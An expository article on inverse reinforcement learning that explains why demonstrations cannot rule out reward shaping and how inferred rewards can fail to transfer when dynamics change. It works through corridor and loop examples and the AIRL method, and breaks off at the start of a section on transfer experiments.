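# Reward shaping in inverse reinforcement learning and how it can distort what an agent learns to do

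## What reward shaping is, and why demonstrations cannot rule it out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. A designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total large. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of behaviour, such as a log of how skilled drivers drive, and infers a reward function that would account for it. Engineers can then train a new agent on the inferred reward, in the same surroundings or different ones.

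Demonstrated behaviour never fully determines the reward function. An inferred reward can combine the demonstrator's goal with shaping, which is extra reward that changes how the total is spread over the steps. Designers add shaping on purpose to speed up learning, but inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can also infer it by accident. It is often harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it can badly mislead an agent trained on the inferred reward in a different environment.

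### Rewards, values and advantages

Suppose a cleaning robot moves along a strip of three squares: a far square, a middle square and a charger. Its state, s, is the square it is on. In each state it has two actions: forward moves it one square nearer the charger, and back moves it one square away, except on the far square, where back leaves it in place. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state, s', when the robot takes action a in state s. In general the dynamics can be random, with a probability for each possible next state, but in this example they are not. The episode ends at the charger. The reward is 10 for the step onto the charger and 0 for every other step.

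A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The return of an episode is its discounted total reward, which is the first step's reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight from the far square to the charger has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Here, the optimal policy is to always go forward.

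The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Under the optimal policy, the middle square has value 10, the far square 9, and the charger 0, since nothing follows it. The action value Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus γ times the value of the next state. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than following the policy. Going back from the middle square leads to the far square, which has value 9, so the action value is 8.1 and the advantage is −1.9. Going back on the far square has advantage −0.9. Going forward has advantage 0 on both squares, and no action can have a positive advantage over an optimal policy.

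### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They argued for recovering the reward instead of copying the policy, calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The robot's policy is a list of moves for three particular squares, whereas "ten for reaching the charger" would still make sense in a larger flat with different walls.

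*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives the same reason and also applies it to rewards that an algorithm learns from people's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Economists have studied the problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to recover the preferences behind their choices.

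Ng and Russell already recognized the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards that are small and simple and that clearly separate the expert's policy from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but a preference for such rewards is not evidence that the expert had one, and many of the remaining candidates differ from the true reward in much less obvious ways.

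### Shaping and the bicycle

An agent that is rewarded only at the goal has little to learn from at first, because it may almost never get there by acting at random. Reward shaping adds a second reward F to the task reward R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) defines the practice as training the agent on R + F while its designers still judge it by R alone.

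The standard example of reward shaping going wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Bahrpeyma recounts that the agent, rewarded for progress towards the goal, rode in circles, collecting the shaping reward repeatedly without arriving. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

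If the cleaning robot gets an added bonus of 3 for every step that brings it nearer the charger, with no penalty for moving away, driving straight there from the far square earns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. Shuttling between the far and middle squares for ever earns 3 on every second step, which comes to 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy no longer reaches the charger.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove that with a progress-only bonus, an agent can repeatedly collect a positive bonus by following any closed loop along which the measure of progress varies. On their 9 × 9 grids, where an agent must find the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells can earn a discounted bonus of about 2.0, comparable with the return for reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any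 of their 20 training runs with such a bonus.

### The potential-shaping theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. Their answer was to give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and to make the bonus for a step the discounted change in potential:

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Adding a bonus of this form to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. The proof, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, restate, takes only a few lines. Write out the discounted bonus over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

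[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. All the middle terms cancel in this way, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a process that runs forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first of these terms shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds for any dynamics, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

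For the cleaning robot, let the potential be 3 on the middle square and 0 on the other two. Stepping from the far square to the middle now adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward, and stepping back adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. A round trip is worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0, so the robot no longer gains by shuttling back and forth. Driving straight to the charger earns 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, the same as without shaping. The table compares this reward with the others and includes the advantages from earlier as a fourth column, because they can also serve as a reward.

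| Step | Goal reward only | With progress bonus | With potential shaping | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far square, forward | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Far square, back | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Middle square, forward | 10 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Middle square, back | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.9 |

The advantage column is a case of potential shaping. Its four numbers are the goal reward plus the bonus that comes from setting Φ to the optimal value function (9, 10 and 0). An agent trained on any column except the progress bonus learns that going forward is best.

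Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the potential form, then adding it changes the optimal policies for some dynamics and some task reward. For example, raising the robot's reward at the charger from 10 to 11 does not have this form, because no potential with value 0 at the charger produces the change. It makes no difference to the best policy on the three-square strip, but if there were a second charger worth 10.5 at the same distance on the other side, the extra 1 would reverse the robot's choice. The potential form is thus the only additive bonus that is safe for a designer who does not know the dynamics. Jenner and colleagues show that this holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves it makes. For a single task with known dynamics and a known reward, more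 changes are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set.

The proof holds only if the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), vanishes, and it does not always vanish in an episode that stops after a finite number of steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1000 and 10. From a start with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first state has the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Removing the bonus on the final step does not fix this, because the potentials of the states just before the end can be unbalanced in the same way. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero at whichever state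 ends the episode. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀) for every episode, so the guarantee holds again.

When potentials are negative, as they are if a designer uses minus the distance to the goal, this rule gives a positive bonus for the step into any final state, including a fatal one. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, with distance measured in a straight line, an agent halfway to the goal gets a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the shaping bonuses add up to the same total either way, so dying is never optimal. But the theorem only guarantees which policy is best, not how an agent learns it, and the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

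### What demonstrations leave open

The theorem is useful to a designer, but it also limits what an observer can learn about the reward from behaviour alone. If potential shaping never changes the best policy, an expert who follows that policy behaves the same way with or without shaping. An observer who watches the cleaning robot drive to its charger cannot tell whether its reward is the first, third or fourth column of the table. The potential can take any value in each state that does not end an episode, and watching for longer does not reveal any of these values. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no IRL method that sees only optimal demonstrations can in general tell these rewards apart, unless its designers restrict the kind of reward function it may learn.

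Demonstrations from a perfect expert leave even more open than shaping, since they do not distinguish a charger worth 10 from one worth 11. They also fit real experts badly. If the model expert never errs, a single wrong turn in the data has probability zero and no sensible reward can explain it. Most IRL research therefore uses a noisy expert. In the maximum-entropy model, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Solving this problem gives three equations:

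Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here E[V(s')] is the average value of the next state under the dynamics, and the sum in the second line runs over the actions. The expert takes better actions exponentially more often but still takes worse ones sometimes. Researchers call these Q and V "soft" because the logarithm in the second line is a smoothed version of taking the largest Q. Kang proves that the same equations follow from a model used in economics, in which the decision-maker always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that only the decision-maker can see. An observer who has only records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models.

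Taking the logarithm of the third equation gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

and the right-hand side is the soft version of the advantage. In this model, then, the frequencies with which an expert chooses each action are a direct reading of its advantages. For the cleaning robot with its original goal reward, the equations yield an expert that goes forward 78% of the time from the middle square and 62% of the time from the far square. The logarithms of the four action probabilities are −0.25 and −1.52 on the middle square, and −0.48 and −0.97 on the far square.

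Noise of this kind does carry some information that perfect behaviour lacks. A robot with a charger worth 11 would turn back less often, so the size of the reward shows up in the rate of mistakes. Shaping does not show up at all. Add a potential-based bonus to r, and both Q(s,a) and V(s) fall by exactly Φ(s), so that their difference and every action probability stay the same. The converse also holds. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, two econometricians, with the proof in 2002 that two reward functions on states and actions produce the same noisy behaviour only if they differ by

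γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. With the dynamics and discount factor known and the data unlimited, shaping is what remains undetermined, and it is the whole of what remains. Magnac and Thesmar closed the gap by assuming that one action in each state has a known reward. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is the replacement, whose cost is part of the model from the start. The missing information comes from outside the behaviour.

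The expert's log-policy is one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Shaping the expert's true reward with the soft value function as the potential gives r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), which is the soft advantage and equals log π(a|s). An agent that trains on this reward in the same environment, with the same entropy bonus, reproduces the expert's policy exactly. It doesn't need to look ahead, because the value of every state is now log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0 and the reward for each step already includes the results of the expert's planning. Fu and colleagues accept the advantage as a valid reward but call it heavily entangled, because it scores each action against the best policy for the original dynamics, and those scores may be wrong if the dynamics change, for example when a wall is moved.

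Many current methods arrive at this entangled reward by training two models against each other. Solving the three equations again for every candidate reward is slow and requires knowledge of the dynamics. Adversarial methods instead train a discriminator, a classifier that receives a mixture of steps from the expert and from a learning agent and estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent's reward is a function of D that differs between methods but is higher for steps that look like the expert's. The two train in alternation, the classifier to tell the sources apart and the agent to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. Kang notes that with equal numbers of steps from each source, the log-odds of an ideal classifier, log D − log(1 − D), equal the log of the ratio between how often the expert produces the step and how often the agent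 does. Fu and colleagues build the classifier as D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the agent's current policy and f is a learned score meant to serve as the reward. Once the agent matches the expert, the ideal classifier outputs one half everywhere. This requires exp f to equal π(a|s), which is now the expert's own action probability, so the learned score is f = log π(a|s), the expert's soft advantage.

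## A corridor with a moved wall: the same shaping stored in two ways

An agent that trains on the expert's advantage after a wall has moved can fail completely, even though the advantage is a shaped version of the goal reward and potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics. We can work out why by hand in a corridor with four states.

### The training corridor

The agent starts in state S, from which it can go left to L or right to R. At L and R, it can go forward, towards the goal G, or back to S. In training, going forward from L leads to G, but a wall blocks the way from R, so an agent that goes forward there stays at R. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

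The best policy is to go left and then forward. From L the agent collects 1 on its next step, so V(L) = 1. S is one step further away, so V(S) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The best move from R is back to S, so V(R) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Nothing follows G, so V(G) = 0.

These values give the following advantages:

- S, left: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- S, right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171
- L, forward: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0
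- L, back: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19
- R, forward: 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081
- R, back: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0

### Two agents after the wall moves

Now suppose someone blocks the way at L and opens it at R, so the only route to the goal is to go right and then forward. An engineer trains two new agents from scratch in the changed corridor.

The first agent's reward is a lookup table of the six advantages. It depends on the state and action but not on where the action leads. The second agent's reward is the goal reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches. The potential Φ is the old value function: 0.9 at S, 1 at L, 0.81 at R and 0 at G.

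| Step | Where it can happen | Stored by state and action | Computed from the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left, to L | both corridors | 0 | 0 |
| S, right, to R | both corridors | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| L, back, to S | both corridors | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| R, back, to S | both corridors | 0 | 0 |
| L, forward, to G | training only | 0 | 0 |
| R, forward, stays at R | training only | −0.081 | −0.081 |
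| L, forward, stays at L | changed corridor only | 0 | −0.1 |
| R, forward, to G | changed corridor only | −0.081 | 0.19 |

The two rewards agree on every step that can happen in training, and an agent trained there on either one would learn to go left and then forward. They differ only on the two steps that become possible when the wall moves.

With the lookup table, the route to the goal scores −0.171 + 0.9 × (−0.081) = −0.2439. Going left scores 0, and so does every push at the wall afterwards. The table contains no positive numbers, so no policy can total more than 0, and the agent goes left and pushes at the wall forever.

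With the transition reward, the route to the goal scores −0.171 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0. The first step left still scores 0, but each push at the wall now gives a reward of −0.1. From the second step onwards, these penalties add up to 0.9 × (−0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = −0.9, so the agent goes right and reaches the goal.

### Why the storage decides the outcome

The second agent succeeds even though its potential is out of date. Among the states before the goal, Φ is still highest at L and lowest at R, which is now the wrong way round. But the shaping theorem holds for any potential, even a misleading one. On any path from S, the shaping terms cancel to −Φ(S) = −0.9. The path to the goal therefore has a shaped return of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while a path that never reaches the goal has a shaped return of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. A bad potential can still slow learning, because the agent must accept a loss of 0.171 on its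 first step before it discovers the gain.

The lookup table breaks this cancellation. Fu and colleagues write a reward of this kind as

r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s,a) is the state to which the action led in training. The table contains the result of that calculation and no longer contains T. When the agent pushes at the wall at L, it receives the number for a successful arrival at G, which was 1 − 1 = 0. When it goes forward from R and reaches G, it pays the old charge for standing still. The potential that one step adds is no longer the potential that the next step subtracts, so in the changed corridor the table is not a shaped version of the goal reward.

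The goal payment may cause part of the trouble, because "forward at L pays 1" is correct only while forward leads to G. To separate this effect from that of the stored shaping, we can change the corridor to pay 1 for a final step out of G instead of for the step into it. The goal reward then depends only on the current state, so a lookup table of the goal reward alone would guide an agent correctly after the wall moves. The advantages are all multiplied by 0.9, and the agent that trains on them still pushes at the wall, now entirely because of the stored shaping.

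An agent that trains on the noisy expert's soft advantage, with the same entropy bonus, adapts even less when a wall moves. Every state still has value 0, because the calculation in the previous section did not involve the dynamics. So the agent reproduces the expert's policy exactly in any corridor with the same states and actions, wherever the walls are.

The transition reward has a weakness too. Its value for the step from R to G is correct because the example assumes that entering G gives a reward of 1 from either side. No agent takes that step in the training corridor, so no demonstration can confirm the assumption.

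### Testing whether a use tolerates the ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a general way to analyse such cases. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce. For inverse reinforcement learning, f(R) is the behaviour of an expert whose reward is R. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same output for both. These groups divide up the set of possible reward functions, and the paper calls this division the invariance partition of f. A learner with unlimited data can find the group that contains the true reward, but it cannot tell from the data which member of the group is the true one.

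This may not matter, depending on the use to which someone puts the learned reward. The paper treats the use as a function g as well, such as the function that returns the optimal policies in a particular environment. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In words, any two rewards that the data cannot tell apart must lead to the same result.

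In the corridor, let f return the noisy expert's behaviour with the wall in its original place. The goal reward, the lookup table and the transition reward all produce the same behaviour there, so they belong to one group. If g returns the best policy in that same corridor, all three give left and then forward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this use passes the test in every environment, provided the expert behaves as the learner assumes. Now let g return the best policy after the wall has moved. The goal reward and the transition reward give right and then forward, while the lookup table gives left and then endless pushing. One pair of rewards that share a group but give different policies is enough to fail the test. More demonstrations from the original corridor would not help, because the groups are already defined assuming unlimited data.

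If two rewards have the same action values Q(s,a), anything computed from those values is also the same for both, including a noisy expert's policy. Demonstrations from that expert therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards.

### Moving reward among the possible next states

For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, potential shaping is all that a noisy expert's behaviour leaves undetermined. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, and this introduces a second freedom, which they call S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if

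E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')]

for every state and action, where the average is over the next states S' that the training dynamics produce. Reward can move from one possible next state to another as long as the mean for the action stays the same.

Suppose the way from L to G in the corridor is a door that sticks half the time in training. The goal reward gives 1 if the agent gets through and 0 if it stays at L, with a mean of 0.5. A second reward gives −1 for getting through and 2 for staying, also with a mean of 0.5. An expert that maximizes expected return behaves the same way under both. If someone then repairs the door so it always opens, the agent still goes to the goal under the first reward. It avoids the goal under the second, because going forward from L now always gives −1.

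In the original corridor, each action has only one possible next state, so the action's mean reward is the reward for reaching that state. Transitions to any other state have probability zero and don't affect the mean, so S'-redistribution can give them any reward. The reward for going from R to G could be 0.19, −0.081 or −1000 without changing behaviour in training. The last two columns of the table above differ only on these impossible transitions, so the lookup table and the transition reward are S'-redistributions of each other. Behaviour in the original corridor therefore can't be used to tell them apart, even though the difference decides whether the agent reaches the goal once the wall has moved.

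Even complete knowledge of the action values would not remove this freedom. The paper's proof rearranges the definition of Q into

mean reward of (s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (mean value of the next state)

so the action values determine the mean rewards, and the mean rewards determine the action values. Nothing finer than the mean enters the equation. For going forward at R in training, Q is 0.729, and 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0. This is the correct reward for pushing at the wall at R, and it gives no information about what reaching G from there would pay. Skalse and colleagues show that action values determine the reward up to S'-redistribution, while advantages and noisy policies determine it up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping together.

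### What survives a change of dynamics

The same paper's result on transfer follows from this freedom. When the dynamics change after training, any number can be assigned to each state-action pair whose next-state probabilities have changed. There is then a reward that fits the training data as well as the true reward does, and whose mean for each of those pairs under the new dynamics is exactly the assigned number.

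For each changed pair, the proof solves two linear equations for the rewards of the possible next states. One keeps the mean reward under the old probabilities unchanged, and the other sets the mean under the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For the sticking door, let x be the reward for getting through and y the reward for staying. The old dynamics require 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. Once the door always opens, the mean reward for going forward is x, so a mean of −1 requires x = −1 and y = 2.

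Moving the wall in the original corridor changes two pairs, forward at L and forward at R. Suppose the learned reward correctly gives 1 for entering G from either side, but also gives c for pushing at the wall at L. The training data cannot rule this out, because L has no wall in training. From the start, pushing forever is worth 9c and the route to the goal is worth 0.9, so the agent stays at the wall if c is above 0.1.

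Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the stronger result that if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, the standard models of an expert cannot guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. Rewards that were indistinguishable in training can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a scale that measures how differently they rank policies.

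Their example is a grid that wraps around at the edges and has a slippery floor in training. The action "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for every rightward move, diagonal or straight, and −1 for every leftward one. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both give 0 for straight moves up and down. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for the action "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". Without the slipping, the best action is "right" under the first reward and "left" under the second.

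In these theorems, a tiny change in the dynamics can do as much damage as a large one because the rewards can be any size. Suppose the door sticks 50% of the time in training and 49% afterwards. For a reward function to fit the training data and give going forward an average reward of −1 afterwards, it must assign −74.5 to getting through and 75.5 to staying. Such a reward function exists, but a learner biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose it. Skalse and Abate note that their analysis covers the worst case, and that a learner's bias among the rewards that fit can make a good outcome likely if the true reward is of the kind it favours. The theorems therefore show that the data alone cannot guarantee transfer, but they don't show that transfer usually fails.

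The form in which an algorithm stores its reward is one such preference. An algorithm that stores a separate entry for every transition leaves the step from R to G at its pre-training value. One that uses a formula with a term for arriving at G and another for the change in potential calculates that step's value from what happened on other transitions. If the goal term is right, the learned reward is safe under all dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive constant are the only changes that preserve its ranking of all probability distributions over courses of events.

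Restricting the reward to states and actions removes S'-redistribution, because the reward can no longer vary with the next state, but it does not remove shaping. Skalse and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are deterministic, the state and action determine the next state, so every potential-based bonus can be written as a function of state and action, as in the lookup table. Restricting the reward further, to the state alone, can remove the shaping under some conditions.

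Much current research nevertheless uses state-action rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. They measure how strongly the expert's policy responds when the weights move in a given direction. The policy does not respond to directions that correspond to potential shaping. In the training corridor, one such direction is lowering the potential of L by 1, which subtracts 0.9 from the reward for going left at S and adds 1 to the reward for both actions at L. The added 1 comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9, so the two changes cancel whenever the agent passes through L. After the wall moves, the agent can stay at L and collect the extra 1 on every push. The same change in the weights therefore has no effect in one corridor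 and a large effect in the other, so a reward learned in a single environment transfers only to environments where the directions that have no effect are sufficiently similar.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by assumption. They assume that the two environments share one state-action reward and select it from the candidates with an anchor, a rule that fixes the average one-step reward in each state under some chosen policy. In the version of the corridor that rewards the step out of G, a correct anchor could specify a reward of 1 for this step and 0 for going left at S, or back at L or R. It would recover the goal reward, and the agent would find the new route. An anchor that instead set the reward for the expert's best action to 0 in every state would also select one reward, the advantage, and the agent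 would push at the wall. Hao and colleagues prove bounds on how accurately an algorithm can estimate the selected reward and act on it in the new environment. These bounds apply to the true goal only if the anchor is correct, which the demonstrations cannot establish.

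## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: a changed maze and a disabled robot

An anchor resolves the ambiguity with an assumption about the size of the rewards. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies instead on an assumption about their form. The reward that an engineer carries over to a new environment can depend only on the current state, so it cannot assign the action "forward" a value that was right only while forward led to the goal. A second function captures the shaping during training, and the engineer then discards that function.

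### The training loop

AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a classifier, which has the form D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)) described earlier. The policy's reward for each step is log D − log(1 − D), and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it to improve the policy.

Since D/(1 − D) equals exp f / π(a|s), the reward simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

Averaged over the policy's own choices, the second term is the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy model, so f serves as the reward function.

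The training program knows the current policy's action probabilities and inserts them into the formula, so the classifier doesn't have to learn π. This is the main difference from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method with an unrestricted classifier. When a GAIL agent matches its expert, the ideal classifier outputs one half for every step and contains no information about the task. AIRL's classifier also eventually outputs one half, but only because f equals log π(a|s), and an engineer can extract f.

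An earlier proposal used the same formula to classify whole trajectories, the complete records of the states and actions in an episode, whereas AIRL classifies single steps. Fu and colleagues built the earlier version, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that its estimates varied too much for it to learn well.

But if f can be any function of the state and action, the engineer extracts the expert's advantage, which is the reward that left the agent in the corridor pushing at a wall.

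### Separating the goal from the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two learned functions:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. The aim is for h to learn the shaping and g to learn the goal. If the true reward r depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the expert's soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g = r and h = V fit it exactly.

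Restricting g to the state is essential. If g could also depend on the action, setting g to the advantage and h to zero would fit just as well as the first solution.

Even when its reward depends only on the state, AIRL can represent a reward for arriving in a state, because that is a shaped version of a reward for being there. A reward of 1 for entering a goal state equals a reward of 1/γ for the next step taken from it, plus shaping with a potential of 1/γ at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The recorded episode must therefore continue for at least one step after the agent arrives. A penalty for effort depends on the action itself, and in general no function of the state can replace it.

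### When a state-only reward is the right one

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. They prove that AIRL's g is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state, the training environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition they call decomposability, and the classifier reaches its optimum.

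The proof sets the learned f equal to the true advantage:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

g(s) − r(s) − h(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s') − h(s'))

The left side has the same value wherever the agent goes next, so the right side must too. Therefore, h differs from V by the same amount at every state the agent can reach in one step from s.

Decomposability extends this to the whole environment by requiring every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If this condition holds, then h = V + k for a single constant k, and substituting this into the equation gives g = r + (1 − γ)k. The learned g is the true reward plus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy unless the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

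A loop of three states shows what can go wrong without the condition. From S the agent can go to A or B, and from either it can only return to S. The true reward is 1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B and 0 for leaving S, and the discount factor is 0.9. A and B are linked because S leads to both. S is not linked to either, because no state leads both to S and to another state.

If A and B have a potential of 10 and S has a potential of 0, shaping the true reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for leaving S, 1 − 10 = −9 for leaving A and −1 − 10 = −11 for leaving B. The shaped reward still depends only on the state, so g can learn it. A trip from S to A and back is worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward, and the two rewards can't be distinguished from any behaviour in the loop.

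Suppose the agent then gains a third action, waiting at S. Under the true reward, waiting earns nothing and circling through A forever earns about 4.7. Under the learned reward, waiting earns 9 on every step, or 90 in total, so the agent never leaves S. If the expert had been able to wait during the demonstrations, that action would have linked S to A and B and removed the ambiguity.

Fu and colleagues point out that adding such a waiting action in every state satisfies the condition if the agent can get from any state to any other. The training corridor satisfies it only because an agent that pushes against the wall at R stays where it is. An environment whose state includes a step counter never satisfies it, because no state can lead in one step to both a state at step 5 and a state at step 6.

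In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found that Fu and colleagues had left the role of actions in their condition unclear, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. Their counterexample is an environment in which every state can lead to every other but the agent has only one action. All the states are therefore linked, but the agent's behavior reveals nothing about its reward because it never makes a choice.

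They replace the condition with an exact one. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant potential, there is a state where the expected potential of the next state depends on the action. In the loop, the potential of 10 on A and B violates this, because both actions at S lead to a state with potential 10. In a deterministic environment, the exact condition holds if and only if all states are linked. In a random one, linking is still enough if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

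Cao and colleagues also show how to test whether any state-only reward can explain a noisy expert. The test looks for a value v(s') for each state such that

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b])

for every state and every pair of actions a and b. In an environment with 16 states and four actions, this comes to 48 independent comparisons with only 16 unknown values, so most policies would fail. An engineer who knows the dynamics can therefore discover from the demonstrations that a state-only reward is the wrong assumption. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since a reward that depends on actions also passes if it happens to be a shaped version of a state-only one.

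### Whether a transferable reward must depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. This conflicts with the potential-shaping theorem. Take a state-only reward r(s) and any potential Φ that is not constant, and form

r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This reward depends on the next state, but it has the same optimal policy as r under any dynamics. It therefore meets Fu and colleagues' definition of disentangled for every dynamics, so the converse is false as stated.

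Their proof uses the three-state loop. They shape the reward with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, and store the shaped reward by state and action. With a discount factor of 0.9 (they use 1), the action that leads to A gets 0.9, the action that leads to B gets −0.9, and both steps back to S get 0. They then swap the destinations of the two actions at S. The agent still chooses the action with the stored reward of 0.9, but that action now leads to B, so the agent gets a true reward of −1 each time it returns to S.

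If the same shaping depends on the state the agent actually reaches, the swap does no harm. Arriving at A is still worth 0.9 and arriving at B −0.9, so the agent changes actions and goes to A. The proof shows only that shaping stored by action can fail.

For rewards on states and actions, the converse does hold. Suppose the dynamics make all actions in a given state lead to the same next state. A state-only reward makes those actions equally good, so a learned reward with the same optimal policy must assign them all the same reward. The same argument applies to every state, so the learned reward cannot depend on the action.

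With this correction, an engineer using AIRL can get a reward that transfers either by discarding h or by keeping all of f and computing it from the transitions that occur in the new environment. In theory, both rewards give the same best policy if g is right, even if h is inaccurate.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by training an expert on a known reward and hiding that reward from the learner. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward in an altered environment and scored the agent with the true reward.

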